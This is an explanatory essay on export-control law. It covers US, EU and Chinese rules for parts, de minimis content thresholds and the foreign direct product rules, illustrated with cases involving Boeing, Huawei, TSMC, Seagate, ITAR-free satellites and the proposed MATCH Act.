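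A firm might develop a pressure sensor for both a listed army truck and an ordinary fire engine, but sell it only to the army for the first two years. Ground 4 still applies if the firm has, for example, a marketing plan from the design stage that covers both vehicles, because neither first use nor market share counts. If the firm wrote the plan only after an export inquiry, ground 4 does not apply, and the sensor is specially designed until a fire engine that uses it goes into production.

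A dealer in old parts seldom has such a file. The dealer can use ground 3, which requires no development history, and rely on the other grounds if the papers are found later. BIS acknowledged that the documentation requirement was stricter than many exporters were used to. The definition kept the old idea that a part made for both markets is not specially designed, but added a duty to prove it. This favours manufacturers with good archives. BIS nonetheless argued that small firms would gain, since they would need less legal help with a defined term than with an undefined one.

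### What the critics said

Most of the 31 comments on the 2012 draft called it an improvement on the first attempt, but many objected to its complexity and its treatment of small modifications. The draft covered a part only if the listed item needed it "to function as designed", and commenters asked whether a military vehicle needs its anti-lock brakes or airbags in that sense. BIS settled the question by extending paragraph (a) to every part for use in or with a listed item. It accepted that (a) would sometimes cover too much and relied on the exclusions in paragraph (b) to correct this.

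Several commenters wanted a release for insignificant parts. BIS refused to write one, because exporters would disagree about what was significant, and offered the three-department ruling instead. *U.S. Government Begins Implementing Export Control Reforms* (2013), by the law firm Orrick, judged that the definition raised at least as many questions as it answered. That seems too harsh for parts, where most of the steps have a yes-or-no answer, but it is fairer for whole machines, whose status depends on "peculiarly responsible" alone.

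### Shared parts that matter to the weapon

A more serious weakness is that ground 3 excludes a part from the definition because of who else uses it, no matter how much the weapon depends on it. In BIS's example, a company designs a radiator in the 1980s for large military transport vehicles, which cannot run without it. The price falls, and a manufacturer puts the same radiator in a fire truck that enters production in 2010. The radiator is no longer specially designed, regardless of its original purpose or significance. The rule sets no minimum number of fire trucks, and a discontinued model would count because it is enough that the truck "was" in production. BIS saw an advantage in this, because a part's status does not keep changing as its sales rise and fall.

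BIS explained in 2012 that general-purpose integrated circuits are not specially designed even when they go into controlled items. So a missile maker's custom bracket may need a licence while the off-the-shelf processor that runs the guidance software does not, unless a list entry covers the processor by its performance or a catch-all control on end use applies. The memory circuit that the missile regime uses to illustrate its broadest phrase would usually not count as specially designed under the American test. Both halves of that test also apply to software, but generally not to technology, the class in which the US list puts AI model weights.

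There is a reasonable case for releasing shared parts from control. Once fire-truck makers can buy a radiator freely, requiring a licence for the military order may do little more than send the buyer to another dealer. BIS also argued that if a shared part still warrants control, the government should list it by name. The safety of the release therefore depends on how current the list is. An agency can add an entry to its national list fairly quickly, but a regime's list changes only by consensus.

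## Deciding when a controlled part brings the whole product under control

An exporter who knows that a part is controlled still has to work out how the rules treat an ordinary product containing it. For example, the furniture-equipment firm from the first section has a $200,000 wood-cutter that no entry covers, but the machine contains a listed $20,000 controller. Under some rules, the controller stays controlled inside the wood-cutter whatever its share of the price. Under others, whether it does depends on the controller's importance, weight or cost.

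### The see-through rule

The ITAR have the strictest rule. A defence article stays under the ITAR after someone builds it into another product, unless the regulations make a specific exception. Lawyers call this the see-through rule, because officials look through the product to the part. The product does not itself become a defence article, but nobody can ship it without shipping the part. In practice, the owner therefore needs State Department approval to export the product, and again each time it passes to another foreign country. If the owner removes the part, the rest of the product no longer needs this approval.

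A controlled part can bring a whole product under control even when it makes up a tiny share of the product's price. Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing exported about 90 airliners whose standby instruments contained the QRS-11, a gyroscope on a chip that also had uses in missile guidance. The chip cost less than $2,000, or under 0.004 per cent of the price of a $50 million aircraft. Boeing had no State Department licences for the airliners, and in 2006 agreed to pay $15 million to settle the case.

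By then, the government had moved the chip to Commerce Department control when it was part of such an instrument. Other exceptions followed. BIS's 2015 *De minimis Rules Guidelines* list several "see-through carve-out" items, including some spacecraft and military aircraft parts. The ITAR stops applying to these items once a manufacturer makes them an integral part of certain products under the EAR. They then always count as controlled content in the calculation described below.

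The see-through rule is easy to apply, since an inspector only has to find the part. The part's share of the product's price doesn't matter, so companies can't manipulate that share to avoid control. The rule burdens makers of ordinary products, who can avoid it only by doing without the part.

### The principal element test

The European Union's dual-use list handles the same problem with a general note against defeating the controls by exporting a listed component inside an unlisted product. The note applies when the component is the product's "principal element" and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. Officials decide whether a component is the principal element by weighing its quantity, its value, the know-how in it and any other special circumstances. The Wassenaar Arrangement and other supplier regimes take a similar approach.

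A licensing officer could reasonably decide the wood-cutter case either way. The controller is one component among hundreds and accounts for a tenth of the price, which suggests that it is not the principal element. But it contains most of the machine's know-how, and a technician can remove it in an afternoon. If the firm put the same controller in a $30,000 machine, the controller would account for two-thirds of the price, and the machine would look like a way to ship it. An order for 40 wood-cutters from a buyer with no timber business would be a special circumstance under the note.

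This test has no numerical threshold, so manufacturers can't design a product to fall just below one. But without a threshold, honest exporters often can't apply the test without asking the authorities, and licensing offices in different EU countries may give different answers.

American law has a comparable provision for machines assembled in the United States. Under an interpretation in Part 770 of the EAR, a component physically built into a complete machine needs no separate licence if it is a normal component of such machines and the exporter did not install it to evade a licence. The rule for the complete machine applies instead. An American wood-cutter with the listed controller would therefore usually be treated as a wood-cutter. The percentage rules below apply only to products made abroad.

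### Chemical mixtures

A buyer may be able to distil a controlled chemical out of a mixture. The American and European lists control mixtures containing chemical weapons ingredients according to their concentration. For most of these ingredients, a mixture falls outside the main entry if no single listed chemical makes up more than about 30 per cent of its weight. The EU sets the limit at 10 per cent for some chemicals going to states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

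A chemical's share of a mixture by weight is easier to check than its share by value, because a laboratory can measure it and it does not change with the market. It also roughly indicates how hard it would be for the buyer to recover the chemical. But a limit on the share does not limit the total amount. Ten 1,000 kg drums at 28 per cent contain 2.8 tonnes of the listed chemical. The limit also applies to each chemical separately, so a drum could be 25 per cent one listed chemical and 25 per cent another and still be exempt. To limit abuse, the American rules forbid exporters to add a chemical solely to get round the controls.

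### The de minimis calculation

Until March 1987 the EAR had their own see-through rule, which covered any foreign-made product with any American content, however little. According to BIS's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008), allies objected strenuously, and the United States introduced thresholds to settle what had become a major trade dispute. A 1996 revision extended the thresholds to software and technology and gave the rule its present name.

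BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* sets out the calculation, which the foreign manufacturer has to do for itself:

1. Find the American items incorporated in the product, and classify each one. An item counts as incorporated if the product needs it to function, sellers customarily include it, and it ships with the product.
2. Keep only the items that would need a licence if someone sent them separately to the product's destination. Ignore rules about particular end uses and end users at this stage, and leave out items that could go under a licence exception called GBS.
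3. Value those items at the fair market price where the factory is. This is normally what the manufacturer paid, unless the supplier is an affiliate that gave it a special price.
4. Divide by the fair market price of the finished product where it is sold.
5. Compare the result with the threshold. At 10 per cent or less, the product is outside the EAR for every destination. At 25 per cent or less, it is outside for every destination except those in Country Groups E:1 and E:2, a short list of embargoed or terrorism-designated countries that includes North Korea, Iran and Cuba. Both thresholds have exceptions, covered below.

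Suppose a foreign factory builds a $400,000 machine with $130,000 of American parts. For a sale to a particular country, $40,000 of those parts would need no licence, which leaves $90,000 of controlled content. That is 22.5 per cent of the machine's value, so under the 25 per cent rule the machine is outside American control.

The product is not exempt under the 10 per cent rule, and its controlled share could be higher still for an embargoed country. Almost all American goods need a licence for North Korea, so the other $40,000 of parts may also count, which would raise the share to 32.5 per cent.

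Now suppose the factory cuts its price to $340,000. The controlled American parts then make up 26.5 per cent of the price, and the unchanged machine comes under the EAR in every market where those parts need a licence. At $360,000 the share would have been exactly 25 per cent, and the machine would have stayed outside the EAR. A fall in the local currency could have the same effect as the price cut if the factory pays for its American parts in dollars. The factory could bring the share back down by fitting a $20,000 accessory from a local supplier and charging for it.

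Crossing the threshold only makes the product subject to the EAR. Whether it needs a licence then depends on the classification of the whole product. A wood-cutter with 30 per cent controlled content would still be classified as a wood-cutter, probably under EAR99, and most customers could buy it without a licence. But the end-use and end-user rules, which the manufacturer ignored when counting controlled content, would now apply, so a sale to a missile programme could become illegal. The original wood-cutter, at exactly 10 per cent, would not exceed either threshold if a foreign firm had made it.

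Because step 2 depends on the destination, one product can have a different controlled share in each country, and Washington can change the answer without touching the percentages. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 advanced computing items began to need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying customers with American headquarters. If a foreign product contains such an item of US origin, the item's value now presumably counts towards the threshold for sales to those five countries, where before it would have counted as zero. (Servers also have list entries of their own, which follow the chip.)

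### Software and know-how

Before 2008, a manufacturer had to calculate the American content of hardware, software and technology separately, even when a machine could not run without its software. A rule change that year let manufacturers count some American software as part of the machine. The software has to be "bundled", meaning that it ships with the machine and is configured for it. BIS gives printer drivers as an example.

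For example, a $100,000 foreign-made scanner bound for a country under the 10 per cent rule might contain $6,000 of controlled American sensors and come with $3,000 of American software that also needs a licence there. Under the old method, the hardware was at 6 per cent and so not subject to the EAR, but the software was a separate American item and remained controlled. Under the new method, the two add up to 9 per cent and the whole package is not subject to the EAR. Treasury sanctions may still forbid the sale. If the manufacturer later sends an update or a copy for another user, it exports American software separately, and the software's value can no longer be counted as a small share of the scanner's.

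Software qualifies only if it is lightly controlled, meaning that it is EAR99 software or listed software that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS excluded all other software because some of it can improve the performance of controlled equipment. A manufacturer has to assess the excluded software separately.

When the finished product is itself software, its value includes estimated future sales. If a foreign developer pays $300,000 for controlled American code and has orders worth $1 million, the controlled share is 30 per cent. If it can also document $2 million of expected future sales, the share falls to 10 per cent. Whether a program is under American control can therefore depend on a sales forecast, which must be consistent with the developer's records.

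Technology is even harder to value, because engineers may use American and foreign manuals together. Anyone who wants to use the thresholds for foreign technology mixed with controlled American technology must first send BIS a report that describes the technology, gives its value and explains the valuation. If BIS does not respond within 30 days, the company may rely on its figures until BIS tells it otherwise. If BIS raises questions in that time, the company must wait until BIS agrees. The 1996 rule also required these reports for software. BIS dropped that requirement in 2008 because it and two other departments had reviewed enough software reports to conclude that industry was calculating correctly. It had received too few reports on technology to reach the same conclusion.

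The calculation excludes American technology and source code that a manufacturer used to design or make a product, because they do not count as incorporated in it. A foreign machine designed entirely from controlled American drawings could therefore have an American share of zero. US export controls would then apply to it only through a separate set of rules, the foreign direct product rules.

### Parts inside parts

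Most manufacturers buy assemblies, which may contain American parts they never see. BIS has long advised companies that they need not look for all of these parts. When a foreign firm builds American parts into a distinct working product, and another foreign firm builds that product into something larger, the second firm does not count the American parts inside. Lawyers call this the second incorporation principle. It rests on BIS's advice, and neither the regulation nor its supplement states it explicitly.

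Suppose a foreign supplier makes a $100,000 control cabinet containing $20,000 of controlled American chips. The chips make up 20 per cent of its value, so the cabinet is outside the EAR for most destinations. A machine builder then puts the cabinet in a $300,000 machine, along with $60,000 of controlled parts bought directly from the United States. The builder counts only the $60,000, which is 20 per cent of the machine's value. If it had to count the chips as well, the total would be $80,000, or 26.7 per cent.

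The principle spares companies from tracing every chip through several tiers of suppliers. It also lets a manufacturer whose product is just over the threshold get below it by buying American parts already built into foreign assemblies. The ITAR have no such principle, so a defence article remains controlled however many layers of assembly it is built into.

### Where the threshold is zero

The United States has kept or restored a see-through rule within the EAR for some combinations of product, content and destination. The table simplifies the cases in force in April 2026, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia.

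| Foreign-made product | American content that triggers control | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Computers above a performance limit | Certain listed chips, other than memory | A group of higher-risk countries, with a lower limit for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria |
| Encryption technology | Listed encryption technology | Anywhere |
| Technology drawing on US know-how for the hot sections of jet engines | The know-how, even if engineers only consulted it | Anywhere |
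| Military goods | Certain listed camera equipment | D:5 |
| Anything | Military parts in the 600 series, and satellite parts in a similar group called 9x515 | D:5, but fewer countries for the most minor parts |
| One class of lithography machine, for making advanced chips | Any controlled content | Anywhere, unless the country it first leaves also controls the machine |
| Many other advanced chipmaking tools | One integrated circuit of a listed type | D:5 and Macau, with exemptions |
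| Most remaining listed chipmaking tools | One integrated circuit of a listed type | Certain named companies, and advanced chip plants in D:5 or Macau |

The QRS-11 has dropped off the list since 2015, while chipmaking tools have become a large part of it. A zero threshold also has its greatest effect on these tools. A modern etching machine might sell for $5 million and contain an American chip that costs $5, a millionth of the price. Since nearly every such machine needs chips, a rule triggered by a single American chip covers almost all of them.

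The United States has used the exceptions to this rule to bargain with allies. The zero threshold does not apply to a foreign lithography machine if its home government has put the same machine on its own control list. The January 2025 text of BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* notes that Japan added such equipment to its list in July 2023. An ally can thus keep the United States from controlling its companies' sales by adopting a similar control.

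This part of the law has continued to expand. In that January 2025 text, the last case in the table applied only to sales to companies with a particular mark on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. By April 2026, it also covered sales to plants in D:5 countries and Macau when the seller knows the plants will use the tools to make advanced logic or memory chips. A listed company would therefore no longer be able to avoid the rule easily by buying through an unlisted subsidiary.

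### What a share of the price leaves out

A part's share of a product's value is a poor measure of danger. The Boeing gyroscope and the $5 chip each account for a tiny fraction of the product's price, yet the gyroscope could help guide a missile and the etcher will not run without the chip. An expensive but unremarkable American casting could push a harmless machine over the 25 per cent threshold if the casting needed a licence. The zero-threshold cases are, in effect, those where officials have decided that price is a misleading measure.

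Rule-writers also worry that manufacturers will stop buying the controlled part. In 2008, BIS said that heavier compliance burdens gave foreign firms more reason to buy elsewhere, and that it hoped to reduce the pressure to "design out" American items. Redesign can reduce American sales and also defeat the purpose of the control, because the United States can't use its content rules to control a substitute that a foreign firm has developed.

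### ITAR-free satellites

Commercial satellites are the best-known case. In 1998, after investigations into American companies that had helped China analyse failed rocket launches, Congress ordered commercial satellites and their parts back onto the Munitions List. From March 1999, when the change took effect, one American part could put a European communications satellite under State Department control, and approval to launch it on a Chinese rocket was effectively impossible to get. The French company Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, responded with a satellite it advertised as "ITAR-free". It sold several, and customers launched them on Chinese Long March rockets, which were cheaper than the alternatives.

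Industry groups told Congress that the US share of commercial satellite exports fell from about 73 per cent in 1995 to about 25 per cent in 2005. The US share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue, which includes sales to American customers, fell from just over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to roughly 40 per cent in the following decade. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, estimated in 2012 that the controls had cost American satellite makers $21 billion between 1999 and 2009.

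It is much less certain how much of this the see-through rule caused. The 73 per cent figure comes from four years before the rule changed. American firms also built large constellations such as Iridium during the late-1990s boom, and the market shrank when the telecommunications bubble burst. European governments were supporting their own manufacturers for reasons beyond export law. And only about 20 large commercial satellites were ordered in a typical year, so two lost contracts would move a country's share by ten percentage points.

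The ITAR-free model accounts for only a handful of sales, and most European satellites went on using American parts. That seems to me the best reason to doubt the larger claims, although that sales count leaves out customers who chose a European prime contractor only to have less to do with the State Department.

The model also contained more American parts than its maker believed. In 2013 the American electronics firm Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that included exporting radiation-resistant chips without the right licences. Aeroflex had treated the chips as items controlled by the Commerce Department, but the State Department considered them defence articles. Some of the chips had gone into the supposedly ITAR-free satellites, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line. A manufacturer trying to avoid a see-through rule depends on every supplier classifying every part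 correctly.

Congress returned the decision to the president in 2013, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial communications satellites and many of their parts to the Commerce list, in the 9x515 group. Before 2014, a $200 million European satellite with $30 million of these parts needed American approval for any customer. Now it can go to Brazil without an American licence because its controlled share is 15 per cent. The threshold for China is still zero, and this applies to launches from China too, because the satellite has to be sent there. The reform therefore removed most of the reason to avoid American parts, except for companies that want to use a Chinese rocket.

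### China's 0.1 per cent rule

In October 2025 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) adopted its own content rule. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before sending certain foreign-made goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the item's value. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes this as a de minimis rule and counts 13 categories of metals and alloys whose value a company must measure. The finished goods covered are four categories of permanent magnet and seven of sputtering target, a material that chipmakers use to deposit thin films. The notice also had a clause resembling the American foreign direct product rules.

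The ministry defended the measure by saying that rare-earth items have both military and civilian uses and that controlling them is common international practice, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce*. American law provided a model for the measure's form, but the measure's threshold is 0.1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the American rule.

The American percentage counts the price of the finished component, while the Chinese one counts only the value of the rare-earth material inside it. A magnet might sell for $50 and contain $2 of dysprosium, a metal that helps it keep its strength when hot. In a $1,000 motor module, the magnet is 5 per cent of the price and the dysprosium 0.2 per cent. Under a 25 per cent rule, the Chinese material would almost never bring a product under control. A state whose leverage comes from cheap but hard-to-replace ingredients therefore needs a very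 low threshold, and China chose one that excludes almost nothing.

The notice is less clear about how far along the supply chain the control extends. Its list includes "parts, components, and modules" that contain the magnets, which suggests that the control stops short of a finished car or robot. But MOFCOM also supplied a declaration for each seller to give the next buyer, which says that any independently usable item built from the goods is covered if its Chinese content is above 0.1 per cent. On that reading, a $40,000 car would need a Chinese export licence once it contained a little over $40 of the listed materials. The declaration also states the percentage and requires the buyer to pass on a new declaration. This is close to the opposite of the American second incorporation principle, because the Chinese content keeps counting at every stage.

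Officials would in principle refuse licences for military users and for uses that might improve military capabilities. They would decide case by case on goods used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, to make memory chips with at least 256 layers, or to research AI with potential military uses.

The 0.1 per cent test was due to start on 1 December 2025. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), a notice dated 7 November, suspended it until 10 November 2026, together with five other October notices. No company has yet had to apply for a licence because of the test, so nobody knows whether manufacturers could trace such small amounts or whether Chinese officials could check their figures.

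The day before the suspension was due to expire, China extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, while it negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Trade Alert's database entry *China* (2025) shows that the extension covers Notice 61 and now lists the notice's starting date as 11 January. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on friendly terms on 19 November 2026, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At the time of the first suspension, the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep mapping the Chinese content in their products because the legal framework was still in place (*China Suspends Export Controls Certain Critical Minerals Related Items*). That advice still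 seems sensible, with a few weeks left in the second suspension.

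## Reaching products made abroad with controlled technology

Content rules, including China's, depend on what a product contains. A chip made in Taiwan from Japanese silicon may contain nothing American, so even a zero threshold would not bring it under US control. But its designers probably used American software, and an American machine probably etched its circuits. The foreign direct product rules let the United States claim authority over a product because of how it was made.

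### The two-part test

Section 734.9 of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contained 13 versions of the rule in April 2026. All have the same two-part structure, and a foreign-made item comes under the EAR only if it meets both parts of at least one version.

The first part is the product scope, which concerns how the item came to exist. An item can meet it in two ways:

- It is the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, meaning that someone used the technology or software to make it, with no intermediate product in between.
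- It comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of listed American technology or software, or that has a "major component" of that kind. A major component is any equipment essential to making the item, including testing equipment.

Some versions also require the item to match particular entries on the control list, while others cover all items made in one of these ways, even ordinary ones.

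The second part concerns where the item is going, what it is for or who will receive it. Most versions apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of these facts. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that they are true, so a seller cannot avoid the rule simply by not asking.

### One production line, six orders

Suppose a foundry in Taiwan, which makes chips to other companies' designs, produces a $2 charging chip and a $10,000 AI chip on the same line. The line has a Dutch lithography machine, Japanese coating equipment and one American etcher, but neither chip contains an American part.

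The etcher is enough to meet the product scope. Its maker built it using listed American technology, so it is a direct product of that technology. The foundry cannot make the chips without it, so it is also a major component of the plant. It does not matter that the other machines on the line come from elsewhere, or that the etcher accounts for a small share of the line's cost. (If a chip's designer used listed American design software, the chip might also qualify the first way.)

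The result then depends on the order.

| Order | Version that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charging chip for a phone maker in Finland | None | Outside the EAR |
| Charging chip for Huawei | Entity List, footnote 1 | Needs a licence |
| Charging chip for a Vietnamese firm making a module that Huawei has ordered | Entity List, footnote 1 | Needs a licence if the foundry knows about Huawei's order |
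| Charging chip for a supercomputer in China | Supercomputer | Needs a licence |
| AI chip for an unlisted Chinese cloud company | Advanced computing | Needs a licence |
| AI chip for a company in Germany | Advanced computing | Subject to the EAR, but other rules decide whether it needs a licence |

The AI chip in this example exceeds the performance limits on the US list. The charging chip is not on any list of sensitive products. The foundry can send it to Finland without considering US law, but sending it to Huawei requires US permission.

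The Vietnamese order shows how far the rule can extend along a supply chain. Under the content rules, a company can often ignore American parts inside a foreign assembly it buys. The Huawei version has no such allowance, and it covers chips that will go into any part or equipment Huawei makes, buys or orders.

A distributor rarely knows which machines a foundry uses. BIS has therefore published a model certificate that a supplier can use to state whether its product would be subject to the EAR if sent to certain destinations or buyers. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not consider it sufficient due diligence. BIS can also notify a company that a particular foreign-made item is subject to the EAR.

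### From blueprints to Huawei

The original rule dates from 1959. Without it, a European firm could have bought American blueprints under licence, built a radar from them and sold the radar to the Soviet bloc. Its modern successor, the national security version, is still narrow. It covers the direct products of American technology or software that the United States releases only with a written assurance from the recipient, and the direct products of plants built with such technology. The product must also be subject to national security controls and bound for one of a group of higher-risk countries. Versions for military goods and satellites followed in the 2010s, when those items moved to the Commerce list.

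For decades, few companies outside the defence and electronics industries had to think about these rules. That changed with Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, which BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019. American suppliers needed licences to sell to Huawei, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, could keep making Huawei's chips because the chips' American content was below 25 per cent.

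BIS closed that gap in May 2020 with a version written for Huawei. It covered chips that Huawei or its affiliates had designed, if the foundry used American equipment. But Huawei could still buy a standard chip that another company had designed, even if the same foundry made it on the same machines. In August, BIS removed the design condition, so the rule applied to any chip made with the relevant American tools if Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, or if the chip would go into Huawei's products. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September.

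### From one company to countries and uses

A rule tied to a named company can't restrict exports to a whole economy, so when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS wrote two more versions. The first covered foreign-made goods bound for Russia if they were on the US control list, and BIS later extended it to many ordinary industrial goods, identified by customs code. The second covered almost any product made with listed American technology or software if a named Russian military buyer was involved. The United States exempted exports from countries that adopted similar controls, which gave allies a reason to write their own rules. BIS added a version for Iran in 2023.

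In October 2022, BIS began covering Chinese buyers it had not named, because a new company could design an AI chip and order it from TSMC before US officials had heard of the company. The advanced computing version of the rule covered chips above certain performance limits, and computers containing them, whoever the buyer was. It first applied to China, and in 2023 BIS added other countries through which chips might reach China. BIS (2025) then extended it worldwide as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger scheme that the government later abandoned. The worldwide wording was still in section 734.9 in April 2026.

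The supercomputer version, also from October 2022, deals with a buyer who connects many less powerful chips, so it has no performance limit for the individual chip. A foreign-made item can come under the EAR if the seller knows that someone will use it to build, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China. This is one of the few places where export law controls an ordinary part because of the machine it will go into, but officials still need evidence about that machine.

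By 2024, the remaining gap was further up the supply chain, in chipmaking equipment. A Chinese chipmaker that could not buy an American etcher might buy a foreign one, which might have been built without American technology or plant. In December 2024, BIS wrote two versions of the rule for this equipment. One applied to certain advanced tools going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The other applied to a wider range of tools going to specially marked companies on the Entity List, and later also to advanced-chip plants in those countries.

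Both include an additional way of meeting the product scope. A foreign tool qualifies if it contains a chip from a plant that used the relevant American equipment. The chain of reasoning then has four links:

1. An American company uses listed technology to build an etcher.
2. A Taiwanese foundry uses the etcher to make a $5 control chip.
3. A Korean company puts the chip in its own $5 million deposition machine.
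4. The Korean machine is now subject to the EAR if it is going to a covered plant in China.

Nothing in the Korean machine has to be American, and its manufacturer may never have dealt with an American company. In effect, this version combines the method of the foreign direct product rules with a see-through rule for chips. It complements the zero-threshold content rules, which cover tools containing an American chip. A toolmaker would have to find chips made without American equipment to avoid both sets of rules.

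BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, where the most important foreign toolmakers are based, among other countries, from the licence requirement for advanced tools. The rules for AI model weights use another version of the test, based on the chips used to train the model.

### What happened to Huawei

Huawei's revenue fell 29 per cent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. About 94 per cent of the fall came from its consumer business, which includes phones, where sales halved from about 483 billion to 243 billion yuan. This fits the timing of the rule, since Huawei could no longer order its own phone processors from TSMC and had to use up its stock.

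The rule does not explain the whole loss. Huawei sold Honor, its budget phone brand, in November 2020 to save that business from the sanctions, which removed Honor's sales from Huawei's accounts. Huawei's phones had also lacked Google's apps since 2019. The United States reduced the rule's effect by licensing Qualcomm to sell processors for 4G phones to Huawei.

In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC used a 7-nanometre process, several years behind TSMC but good enough for a high-end phone. Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan by 2024.

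The Huawei rule formally applied to the new processor too, because SMIC's plants use American tools. But the United States has much less influence over SMIC than over TSMC. TSMC obeys partly because it needs American machines, parts and engineers for every new plant. The United States had already restricted SMIC's access to all of these, and the Chinese government wanted SMIC to supply Huawei. The rule cut Huawei off from TSMC, the world's best foundry, but it could not stop SMIC from developing a weaker substitute with tools it already had.

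### Seagate and the meaning of "essential"

The largest penalty under the Huawei rule went to Seagate, an American company. Between August 2020 and September 2021, Seagate sold Huawei 7.4 million hard drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without a licence. Its two main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei when the rule changed. In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, which BIS said was more than twice the estimated profit on the sales.

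Seagate had made the drives abroad and argued that the rule did not cover them. According to BIS, the company looked only at the last stage of manufacturing when it should have considered the whole process. Seagate's factories used American-designed equipment at earlier stages, including a laser system for inspecting disk surfaces. No part of the inspection system ended up in the finished drive, but testing equipment counts as a major component if it is essential to production.

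Dismantling a hard drive would not show which machine had inspected its disks, so under a rule of this kind exporters have to trace the factory's history, and the government has to obtain factory records when it doubts their answers.

### The chips that reached Huawei anyway

In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, one of China's leading AI chips, and found that TSMC had made its main processor die (the piece of silicon that does the computing). TSMC had been making matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company linked to the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain, and had not dealt with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American authorities, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

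Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies and that Huawei had obtained them all. Huawei's later 910C chip uses two dies, so this would be enough for a million 910Cs before losses in packaging.

Two versions of the rule should have stopped these sales. The Huawei version covered the dies because they were going to Huawei. The advanced computing version would also have covered them, whoever the customer was, if the chips exceeded its performance limits. But both versions depended on TSMC finding out enough about the chip and the customer. A foundry sees the design files and can measure the die, but the chip's final performance also depends on packaging and on choices the foundry may not know about.

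In January 2025, BIS responded by presuming that specified kinds of advanced logic chip are for data centres and exceed the performance limit. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export one now has to overcome that presumption and can no longer rely only on the customer's description. This seems a better remedy than adding names to the Entity List, since the next intermediary will also be unknown when it places its first order.

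In September 2025, BIS also extended the Entity List versions to unlisted foreign companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones, but it suspended this rule in November as relations with China improved. The suspension was due to run until 9 November 2026. An ownership test would probably not have caught Sophgo, because Huawei was not known to own it.

### How long the leverage lasts

The case for these rules depends on American chipmaking tools being hard to replace. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that nearly every advanced plant uses, and two American companies and a German-owned competitor dominate chip-design software. As long as that remains true, Washington can influence a foreign foundry even if the foundry's products contain nothing American.

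The test is also harder to avoid than a percentage threshold. Suppose a foreign plant has 1,000 essential machines, of which 300 meet the American technology test. If the plant replaces 299 of them, its output still comes from a plant with a major American component. Replacing a few machines therefore gives a Taiwanese or Korean foundry no legal advantage, whereas under a 25 per cent content rule, a manufacturer might escape control by replacing one expensive part.

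A Chinese plant has different incentives. It replaces American tools because it may lose access to them, and each replacement leaves it less exposed to the next restriction. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. China had wanted its own toolmakers long before 2020, so the controls did not create this policy, but they gave Chinese plants a strong commercial reason to accept local machines that were worse than foreign ones.

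Foreign governments object that the rules apply outside the United States. A Taiwanese company that sells a Taiwanese chip to a Chinese customer may obey the laws of both places and still face an American penalty. China's suspended rare-earth rules contain a similar clause. The United States and China could eventually both claim authority over the same product, with one requiring a licence that the other tells companies not to seek.

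Both arguments can be true because they concern different periods. The controls work best before substitutes exist, which is also when they give buyers the strongest reason to develop them. A rule-writer should therefore ask how long developing a substitute would take and what the state expects to gain in the meantime.

### The MATCH Act

A dispute over the exemptions for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers was still unresolved in early December 2026. The Dutch company ASML makes deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. SMIC used such machines to make the Mate 60 Pro's processor. The Dutch government already requires export licences for the more advanced models, but American legislators have written a bill to impose stricter controls.

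Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in April 2026. It would direct officials to identify the most important chipmaking equipment and plants, then ask allied governments to match American controls on them. If an ally did not do so within 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction over its exports. Officials could grant one extension of up to 90 days. The controls would include a countrywide ban on selling DUV lithography systems to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

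Under the Senate text, officials could extend jurisdiction by controlling the foreign machine directly, with a zero content threshold, or by restricting the use of essential components already under American control. ASML buys some of its light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, so restricting a component could stop the sale of a Dutch machine. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text offered in April, lists DUV light sources, lasers and optics among the items that officials must review.

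The bill also covers machines that Chinese plants already own. Servicing them at covered plants would require a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Lithography machines need replacement parts and regular adjustment by specialists, so withholding both would gradually reduce what a plant can produce. It would also give Chinese companies a reason to learn to maintain the machines themselves, as Russian airlines have had to do with their Western aircraft.

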